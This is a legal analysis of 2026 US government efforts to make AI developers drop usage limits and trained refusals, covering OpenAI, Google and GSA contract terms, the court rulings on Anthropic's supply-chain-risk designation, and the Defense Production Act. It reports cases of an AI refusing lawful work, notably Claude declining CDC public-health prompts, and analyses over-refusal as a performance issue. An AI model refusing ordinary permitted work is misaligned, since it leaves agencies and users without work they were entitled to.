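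The exact wording matters because OpenAI's announced limits are wider than those in the contract language it quotes. The company lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The quoted language bars the department from using the system to independently direct such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If department policy allowed a strike without human approval, the contract would permit the use, but OpenAI's filter might still block it. If the contract reserves control of the filter to OpenAI, the company has done nothing wrong. Otherwise, the department could argue that OpenAI was using software to enforce a ban it had failed to get into the contract.

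OpenAI says the agreement holds the department to the laws and policies in force when they signed it, even if these later change. The published language gives a date for only one of the department's weapons policies, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and only in a sentence about testing. The promise about human control has no date, so it could just as easily refer to whatever policy applies at the time of a strike. The difference matters because the June memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

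The March amendment provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is a use limit, since only the department can break it. It does not require the model to refuse requests for such surveillance, and it neither excuses nor forbids mistakenly refusing lawful foreign intelligence work.

### Google's duty to adjust its settings

The text of Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work is not public. A source confirmed to Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that it covers "all lawful use". The other known terms come from a report by the technology news outlet The Information. According to that report, as repeated by 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks. Axios contrasts this with the discretion OpenAI says it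 keeps.

If Google's model declines a lawful task, the department would first have to ask Google for an adjustment. The refusal would not yet be a breach, but ignoring the request would be. Google would have to assist, but it would not have to guarantee that the model complies afterwards. "Settings and filters" most naturally means the software around the model, so Google could meet the term by switching off a filter and rewriting the system prompt, even if the model's weights still led it to refuse. To demand more under this term, the department would have to argue that a model's training is one of its settings, which strains the word.

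The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives two more terms from the same report. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, unless people keep appropriate oversight and control. "Should not" is a weak limit on use, and a court might treat it as a statement of hope. "Not intended for" could be more useful to Google, because the department would struggle to claim a warranty of fitness for a task both sides agreed the system was not meant for.

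The other term denies Google any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. The officer whose request the model declined can still rank the sites some other way and order the strike, so Google has controlled only what its product contributed, though the department might call the refusal a veto exercised through software. And although the term denies Google a right to interfere, it does not promise that the product will help.

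### The General Services Administration's ban on refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for agencies across the government, made the most direct attempt to forbid refusals. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but this would not have required retraining the model or altering its weights.

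GSA's draft is good evidence that permission to use a model for any lawful purpose is separate from a promise that the model will comply. If the licence already included that promise, GSA had no need to add a ban on refusals. The government could answer that the ban appeared inside the licence, next to the right to enter data and receive outputs, and only spelled out what that right involved. But a company that signs an any-lawful-use clause without the ban has not agreed to the ban, which GSA thought worth spelling out.

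The draft also shows how hard such a ban is to write. Whether a refusal broke the ban depended on the reason for the refusal, and Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* described the term "discretionary policies" as unclear. The law firm added that safety mechanisms built during training are hard to separate or disable cleanly. Another firm's analysis, Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), read the ban as affecting filters and other guardrails "at the inference level", meaning while the model is running. On that reading, a contractor whose filter blocked a lawful analysis would be in breach and could fix the breach by switching the filter off.

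A refusal would have been harder to deal with if the model declined because its developer had trained it to follow company policy. The ban seemed to cover such a refusal, but the sentence about retraining took away the obvious fix. The contractor might have had to change the system prompt or offer a different model. If it did neither, the refusal would have been a breach that nobody had to repair, though the draft let the agency suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with the problem.

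GSA dropped the ban before it took effect. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a revised draft of 17 June removed both the ban and the any-lawful-purpose licence. The new licence covered only the purposes of the particular contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Under that licence, a refusal built into the commercial product is part of what the government has licensed. Pullin and colleagues also advised contractors to record lawful government requests that commercial models decline, as evidence of the technical limits the contractors were working under.

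### Neutrality rules as a performance standard

The final GSA clause regulates the quality of a model's answers instead, and its language comes largely from the White House budget office. On 11 December 2025, the office's director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which instructs agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a large language model. The model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. The instruction expires in December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, so it would rarely decide a dispute about targeting, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable.

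Neither principle requires a model to answer every question. A bare refusal contains no false statement, so it is hard to call untruthful, but one-sided refusals could break the neutrality principle. For example, a model treats two parties unequally if it criticises one party's tax plan on request and declines to criticise the other's. The budget office suggests tests with pairs of political prompts, which would reveal the difference. Agencies should also make the main requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A biased refusal therefore becomes a reason to end the contract only if the vendor will not fix it.

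The rules may help suppliers in one respect. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy and for the documents, often called model cards, that summarise a model's training, risks and test results. They may also ask what types of output the model's safety filters restrict. Like tests before a purchase, disclosures of a model's refusals make it difficult for an agency to claim later that it expected a model without those refusals.

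The Energy Department has turned the budget office's rules into contract language. Its instruction to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), supplies a clause on the principles and calls for "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". If the test counts an unanswered question as a wrong answer, an ordinary refusal is more likely to breach one of these thresholds than to breach the clause on the principles. Contracting officers must also set out the intended use and its "operational boundaries", which gives a supplier the chance to exclude some tasks from the standard.

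GSA's clause has been in force since 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's purchasing regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Will's detailed summary mentions no ban on refusals, but it quotes a sentence requiring the contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure the LLM to respond to user prompts" that seek factual information or analysis.

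The budget office required models to be truthful *in responding*, while GSA's sentence, read literally, makes responding itself part of the duty. Unlike the March draft, it also expressly covers training. The government could argue that a developer that deliberately trains its model to decline a lawful analysis has not made reasonable efforts to have it respond. It helps the developer that the rest of the sentence concerns accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, and that GSA had deleted an explicit ban on refusals only months earlier. Even on the government's reading, a single refusal would prove little, because the duty depends on what the contractor did when it built the model, and some refusals will occur despite careful work.

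Critics of the earlier drafts still see a risk that officials will pressure vendors. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues that the new standard leaves "a little bit of room" for such pressure, but prefers it to the earlier drafts because it gives officials less basis for doing so.

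An agency that dislikes a model's refusals may not need to prove a breach, because the final clause lets it suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order's value, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor should check that the version it signs includes this protection.

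The clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This could make a use limit that contradicts the clause unenforceable, but it could not remove a refusal trained into the model. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or degrades its performance. A new version that refuses more often would trigger this duty only if the extra refusals count as worse performance, which they probably would for an agency whose work they interrupt.

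### Whether such limits belong in contracts

Some people object to suppliers setting these limits at all. They argue that decisions about weapons and surveillance belong to Congress and to officials who answer to voters, and that a company should not govern the armed forces through its terms of sale. The June memorandum reflects this view. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and stresses the constitutional chain of command. Contracts are also poorly suited to holding public rules. The public cannot read Google's, and the people a surveillance ban protects usually cannot enforce it. The parties can also rewrite the terms whenever they like, as OpenAI and the department did within days.

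Defenders of use limits reply that the government routinely signs licences with restrictions. Defense Department regulations define "restricted rights" in non-commercial software, which generally let the department run a program on only one computer at a time. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes tension in late 2025 between the department and AI developers over the scope of permitted use, before the dispute with Anthropic became public. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls the department's own demand for "all lawful use" "highly unusual language".

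The comparison with ordinary licences is only partly convincing. A limit on the number of computers protects the seller's income, whereas a ban on autonomous targeting restricts which missions the department can carry out with a product it has paid for. One closer example is Sun Microsystems' licence for the Java programming language, which stated for years that the software was not designed or intended for use in nuclear facilities. But that wording mainly protected Sun from liability, and "not intended for" may protect Google in the same way.

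The better reply is that Congress has not set the limits itself. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, so removing the contractual limits would leave only existing law and the department's own policies, which the department can change. Someone who thinks Congress should decide can still accept a supplier's limits until it does.

Neither side of this argument would help a judge much in interpreting a signed agreement, because neither gives a reason to read a permission as a promise. The argument might still persuade Congress to legislate or the department to buy from another supplier. But a statute authorising autonomous strikes would not make a particular model more likely to help with one.

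## Compare the 2026 court rulings on Claude

Two federal courts ruled on Claude's restrictions in 2026, about four weeks apart, and reached opposite results. In both cases, the government wanted to stop buying from Anthropic and to keep defence contractors from using its models, while Anthropic wanted to remain eligible for procurement. Neither court had to decide whether the government may compel a company to supply a model, so a lawyer who cites these rulings in a dispute over a rated order is arguing by analogy.

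### From the ultimatum to the exclusions

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

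Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March. Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead invoke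 the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

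The government had chosen to exclude Anthropic rather than invoke the Defense Production Act, but its announcements were still partly coercive. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in that period. Neither post named a law that would require Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, so the government did not have to show that such a law existed.

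On 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin dates that instruction to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

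Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It needed two cases because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under § 4713. Its challenges to the § 3252 designation and the two social media announcements went to Lin in California. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of a July hearing before Lin, the journalist Parloff (2026) called that designation unprecedented. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

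### The California ruling on open bargaining and sabotage

Section 3252 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems because of a "supply chain risk". Congress defined this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic met this definition by insisting on contract terms that gave it an "operational veto".

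Lin rejected that reading on 27 August. She held that the statute targets "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Anthropic had stated its two bans openly for two years, and during that time the department had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

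Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version, which it called "model poisoning". Lin replied that the department decides when to deploy each new version, and that many other defence software vendors could try the same thing. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

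Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company due process by giving no notice beforehand. The free speech ruling is about retaliation and does not decide whether forcing a company to retrain a model would compel the company to speak.

Lin considered the DPA only as evidence of motive. Days before calling Anthropic a threat to national security, Hegseth had proposed using the DPA, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Lin thought he could not sincerely have believed both. She did not consider whether the DPA would have allowed him to remove the use limits.

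Lin set the designation aside and barred the government from enforcing either announcement, but left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy elsewhere. A government that prepared its rationale more carefully might do better on similar facts. The department's whole written rationale was four pages long, and Michael finished it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Test results showing that Claude declined important tasks would have given the court much more to consider, although they still would not have amounted to sabotage under Lin's reading of § 3252.

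### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on encoded restrictions

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion during the case. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traces Hegseth's determination to Anthropic's refusal. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion.

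On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Katsas and Rao in the majority. The statute before them defines the risk more broadly than § 3252. The risk may come from "any person", and the conduct includes extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Manipulating a system does not require the hostility that subverting one normally implies. On a generous reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks manipulates how the model functions.

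The majority found ample support for the department's decision in the restrictions encoded in Claude, the government tasks those restrictions had blocked, and the uncertainty left by the contract dispute. The first two reasons concern the model rather than the contract.

Much of the evidence about the model came from Anthropic. The majority quoted co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had explained that training makes Claude follow principles such as "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". It also quoted Amodei's statement that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Developers usually publish such descriptions to reassure customers. A company lawyer preparing for a dispute over a rated order should expect the government to quote them as proof that a refusal reflects the supplier's policy.

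Critics attack the majority's reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind. The statute's wording supports him, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress meant hostile manipulation. CCIA argues that the decision widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is not neutral, since it joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable because almost every software vendor decides what its product will and will not do.

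The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted a month earlier. It held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair chance to contest it, satisfied due process. On free speech, it found that the department had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of the company's support for regulating AI.

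Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sat on the panel that refused in April to suspend the exclusion, so her dissent is more notable than one from a judge who had sided with Anthropic throughout. Her opinion is a better source for lawyers to quote than the one-line summary on the Clearinghouse's page for the D.C. Circuit case. According to that summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the statutory definition, but a "not" is probably missing, since that argument would support the majority.

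### The refused prompts at the CDC

The clearest example of Claude refusing official work is still the CDC's experience with the commercial version in 2025. Lin does not describe the prompts that the model refused. But a public health agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and its questions can resemble the requests for help with biological weapons that Anthropic has tried to make Claude refuse. If that is what happened, the refusals were probably a side effect of a safeguard intended for other people.

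The government repeatedly cited the incident in California as one reason it had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin gave it little weight. She found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even negligently, or that it was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem. The company had told the department during the contract negotiations that the issue was "now almost resolved". The Defense Department was also using a different product, Claude Gov. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

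The D.C. Circuit majority, in summarizing its reasons, does not name the government users whose tasks Claude had declined. The CDC incident fits the description and is probably one of the refusals it had in mind. If so, the majority treated refusals by the commercial model as evidence about Claude Gov, the model the department used. That is defensible up to a point, because the same company trains both models and a buyer may reasonably consider how a supplier's other products behave. But the commercial model's refusals are poor evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a military request.

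The department could have offered better evidence from its own tests of each version. Neither Lin's order nor the majority's summary mentions a test in which Claude Gov refused a military task. In a dispute over a rated order, a judge should ask for the test results before drawing any conclusion from the CDC's experience.

A contracting officer who places a rated order for "Claude" without naming a version may receive the one that refused the CDC's prompts. Anthropic's success in making the model usable for the CDC could also hurt the company later, because the government can cite it as proof that Anthropic can reduce refusals for a particular agency when it wants to.

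### How much the refusals mattered

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | Otherwise subverting a system | Otherwise manipulating a product |
| Insisting on contract terms | Open bargaining, not sabotage | Led to a dispute that made performance uncertain |
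| Past refusals | No sign of malice or negligence | Evidence that Claude may not perform as needed |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Refusals hardly mattered to Lin because she was looking for hidden hostility. An ordinary refusal may be a nuisance or even a defect, but it is visible, so it is a poor way to sabotage a customer who tests the product first. The majority was concerned with whether Claude would do what the department needed, and an open refusal can matter as much to that question as a secret one.

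The courts also described what seems to be the same event very differently. The majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin described only an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and noted that nobody had established whether it concerned Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Her version is more detailed, but the majority's better explains why the remark might have worried an official during a war.

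Both rulings could be right about the statutes, because a company may present a risk under § 4713 without presenting one under § 3252. Their constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered the same events but disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on the memorandum's repeated complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press, and on Michael's willingness to sign a contract with a company he had just called hostile. The majority relied on the timing of the exclusion, which came immediately after the rejection of a contract term. There is evidence for both motives, but Lin's explanation better accounts for a ban on contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic.

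### What carries over to a rated order

Both courts distinguished between trained refusals, safety filters and use limits, and this factual distinction is the most useful part of the rulings for a later case. A judge interpreting a rated order would need to make the same distinction, and could start from the sworn declarations that the government failed to rebut in California.

It is less clear whether Lin's findings would bind the government. Anthropic might argue that the department cannot relitigate a point against the same opponent after losing it once. The D.C. Circuit's different view of some of the facts would weaken that argument. Another developer could not use the argument, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that a new opponent cannot hold the government to an earlier loss.

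Both courts also treated the central disagreement as one about contract terms. Lin found that the two bans on military use were purely contractual, and the majority needed the same premise to reject the free speech claim. That premise helps a company that wants to treat a use limit as an ordinary term of sale. It hurts Anthropic if Anthropic argues instead, as Rozenshtein expects, that the limits are part of what Claude is. Anthropic told the court that separating Claude from the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That statement shows the limits matter to Anthropic, but they could matter that much without being a feature of the product.

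The most useful part of the opinion for the government would be the majority's treatment of trained limits as an operational risk. The government could cite the opinion to show that refusals matter to national defence and that a court need not ask whether the supplier meant harm. The same passage could also help Anthropic, because restrictions encoded in Claude are part of the product it sells. The department responded to that product by declining to buy it, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the department could instead have required Anthropic to make a different one.

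The majority's deference does not carry over so easily to a forced sale. Courts have long given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and even Lin, who ruled against the government, agreed that the department could select whichever AI vendor it liked. To force a sale, the government needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. The DPA may supply that authority, and courts would give the president some deference because the Act refers to orders the president "deems necessary or appropriate." But a judge would first have to decide what the Act permits, and the definition of a supply chain risk does not help with that.

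The retaliation ruling would matter only if a rated order looked like a punishment. An order sent to one company the day after its chief executive criticised the department might look like one, particularly if officials explained it on social media, but a routine order sent to several developers would not. Neither court decided whether a refusal breaches a contract, or whether a model that refuses conforms to its description.

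To place a rated order for Claude, the department would also have to lift its § 4713 exclusion or make an exception, because it has formally found the product too risky to use. It would then have to explain the change to a court that might share Lin's doubts about calling a supplier both essential and dangerous.

### Rehearing and appeal

Either ruling could still be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit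 Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. If this court does, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders, which would greatly weaken the government's best authority on trained refusals.

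In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit case was resolved, and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after that. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the appeal as ongoing in October. It is unclear whether the 21 days have started, because the D.C. Circuit case has a pending rehearing petition and is arguably not resolved.

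The paused appeal also concerns a temporary injunction that Lin's final order has since replaced. To challenge the final order, the government would ordinarily have needed to file a separate notice of appeal within 60 days, by 26 October. A lawyer should check the district court's docket for that notice before relying on Lin's reading of § 3252.

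## Decide whether a contractual use limit survives the order

A department that wants fewer restrictions on a model can ask for the same weights without the developer's use limits, or for a model that refuses less. The first demand is easier to justify because the developer's engineers have nothing to change. Suppose the Defense Department sends a developer a rated order for its current model. The developer's contracts normally ban autonomous targeting, but the order replaces that ban with "for all lawful uses." The developer would fill the order if the department restored the ban, but the department refuses.

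The department could instead add a priority rating to a contract it already has. Under § 700.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the developer would then have to give that contract preference from the day it received the change. But the rating would not change the contract's other terms, so the ban would survive. The same section covers amendments to rated orders, mostly changes of schedule, quantity or destination, but it does not let the buyer rewrite the terms of use on its own. To remove the ban, the department needs a new order, which the developer may be able to reject.

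### Terms of sale as a ground for rejection

A supplier must accept every rated order unless § 700.13 provides otherwise. Paragraph (c) lists five grounds for rejection, and the first covers a buyer who will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The supplier must not discriminate among customers. This requirement matters most if the supplier has made special models for some customers.

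The ground clearly covers a buyer who will not pay within 30 days. The government could argue that it covers little more, because terms of sale deal with price, credit and delivery, while a usage policy governs what the customer does long afterwards. The *Special Priorities Assistance* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations give this argument some support, because § 700.54 refers to "terms of sale or conditions of doing business". If "conditions of doing business" covers anything that "terms of sale" does not, a usage policy might be such a condition, and § 700.13(c) does not mention those conditions.

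The developer has the better argument. A customer of a hosted model buys a service and permission to use it, not an object, so limits on that permission are among the main terms of the sale. Commerce also described this ground for refusal broadly in its 2014 Federal Register notice, writing that suppliers need not fill rated orders on terms inconsistent with those of similar unrated orders, or give rated orders more favourable terms. An order that leaves out a ban imposed on similar customers has more favourable terms in the ordinary sense. However, these statements come from Commerce's estimate of the rule's effect on small businesses and are not part of the rule, so a judge would treat them as guidance but would not have to follow them.

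The government could reply that Commerce has deliberately kept the grounds for rejection narrow. In the Federal Register (1984), Commerce said it had dropped a proposal to let suppliers reject some orders for items they had not sold to the buyer in the past two years. It decided that timely acceptance of rated orders mattered more. But that proposal would have let a supplier turn away a new buyer who agreed to all its terms, whereas the terms-of-sale ground covers only a buyer who will not agree to them.

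### When a use limit is regularly established

Section 700.13 does not define "regularly established". The natural meaning is that the supplier adopted the term before receiving the order and routinely applies it to buyers of that kind. A company lawyer should collect dated versions of the usage policy, contracts that incorporate it, and evidence that the company enforced the limit or refused to waive it. Anthropic has a strong record on its two military bans because it had stated them openly for two years and lost the department's business over them. A developer that wrote its first ban a week after an official mentioned the Defense Production Act would have a much weaker case.

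Section 700.54 refers to "a supplier's" established terms, which suggests that the standard is the supplier's own practice, not the industry's. On that reading, the department could not defeat Anthropic's ban by showing that Google sells its models for all lawful uses.

A limit is harder to call regular if the supplier has already relaxed it for some buyers. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan of Jones Walker, 2026) notes that Anthropic's government addendum allowed uses that the company prohibited for civilian customers. The government could argue that a policy with so many exceptions is only an opening offer. It could also cite Emil Michael's claim that the department would have to call Anthropic for exceptions.

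A judge should examine each limit separately. Anthropic already allows government customers to do foreign intelligence analysis, so it could not credibly reject a rated order because the department refused to give up that work. But it kept its two military bans throughout the negotiations, so they could still be regular terms even though the policy around them had changed.

The kind of waiver matters more than the number. If a developer had let one allied defence ministry use its model for autonomous targeting, it would struggle to call its ban on that use a regular term for military buyers. A hundred waivers for novelists writing violent scenes would hardly matter. An unused power to make exceptions is also fairly harmless, just as a shop still has regular prices if its manager can give discounts.

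### If Commerce directs otherwise

All five grounds for rejection apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Defense Department cannot give that direction itself, because Commerce has authorised it only to put ratings on orders. An ultimatum from the Defense Secretary would therefore leave the terms-of-sale ground in place.

A buyer whose rated order runs into trouble would usually ask for special priorities assistance. But under Commerce's § 700.54, that assistance "may not" be provided to someone trying to overcome a supplier's regularly established terms. The Agriculture Department's parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Instances in which assistance must not be provided*, is worded more strictly. A government lawyer could argue that Commerce chose "may not" to keep some discretion. The difference could also be drafting style, since the heading of Commerce's own section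 uses "will not be provided".

Even on the strict reading, § 700.54 restricts only assistance and does not cancel Commerce's express power under § 700.13 to direct otherwise. Commerce would have to use that power deliberately, and a supplier that sued would ask why Commerce had departed from its usual policy.

A direction from Commerce could remove the supplier's ground for rejecting the order, but it could not expand the statute, which ties compelled acceptance to priority. The developer can say that it has already offered the department first place in the queue on its usual terms, and that the department is therefore using a power over timing to get better terms. The government can reply that a supplier could otherwise defeat any order by insisting on a term that no department could accept. The requirement that terms be regularly established removes most of that danger, because a term invented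 to block an order would not qualify.

### The same product on different terms

Rozenshtein writes that the government would say it is demanding the same Claude model, with the same weights and capabilities, on terms without the contractual limits. He writes that Anthropic would say the limits are part of what Claude is as a commercial service, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. He agrees with Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, that neither argument is certain to win.

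For weights already on government machines, the government's description is better, because two copies of the model, one under each contract, would give the same responses with the same probabilities. The question is closer for a hosted service, because the company may also supply monitoring and staff who investigate misuse, and part of that work would have no purpose without the limits. Software companies treat permission as part of the product when they sell the same code in student and commercial editions, but a customer can usually get the wider permission by paying more, so the permission looks like a term with a price.

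According to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), Commerce removed the definition of "item" from § 700.8, so neither side can rely on its old, very broad wording.

Even if the government wins this argument, the developer can still reject the order under the default rules. It can rely on the terms-of-sale ground if the use limit is a term, or on the separate ground for items it does not supply if the limit is part of the product. A company lawyer should plead both in the alternative, since the government then needs either a direction from Commerce that covers both grounds or a different power. Whether the limit is a term or part of the product matters more once the government has such a direction, because the statute supports compelling the sale of an existing product more clearly than ordering the developer to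 make a new one.

### The allocation power and its conditions

The government could instead use its allocation power. It would argue that "upon such conditions" in clause (2) lets the president require use for all lawful purposes. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favours the government. Allocation also avoids the terms-of-sale ground for rejection, because the *Allocation Actions* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations contain no similar list of grounds.

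But the president can attach conditions only to an allocation, which ordinarily means dividing a supply among competing uses. Commerce's rules provide for three kinds of order:

- A set-aside reserves capacity for rated orders.
- An allotment caps the amount available for a specific use.
- A directive makes a person take or refrain from certain actions.

A directive would suit the government best. Commerce's examples of directives include stopping production and diverting materials from one purpose to another, and its 2014 notice adds supplying a particular quantity, size, shape and type of item. None involves changing a seller's licence. An allotment is more like a use limit that the government imposes on buyers. The word "conditions" therefore fits restrictions on how people use scarce goods better than it fits the removal of a seller's restrictions, although Congress did not limit the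 word to restrictions on use.

Commerce's rule against discrimination also helps the developer. Section 700.35(b) forbids a supplier from imposing terms on allocated services that differ from its terms before the order. A use limit already in force would comply, so the government would have to argue that a specific allocation order can override the supplier's existing terms.

The developer's best argument is that there is no shortage, since § 700.30 rarely lets Commerce allocate anything without one. Commerce must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers, which would be hard to do if it wanted one company's model. The government could reply that the supply of Claude without use limits is zero. But that would treat unrestricted Claude as a separate product, which contradicts the government's claim that it wants the same product anyone can buy, on different terms.

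The president might try to avoid Commerce's rules by giving the power to another agency. In March 2020, President Trump put the health secretary in charge of allocating every medical resource needed against the coronavirus, despite the standing order on delegation (U.S. Code, notes to § 4511). The president could issue a similar order for AI, but the new agency would need its own rules, because since 2009 Congress has required agencies with these powers to issue rules setting standards and procedures.

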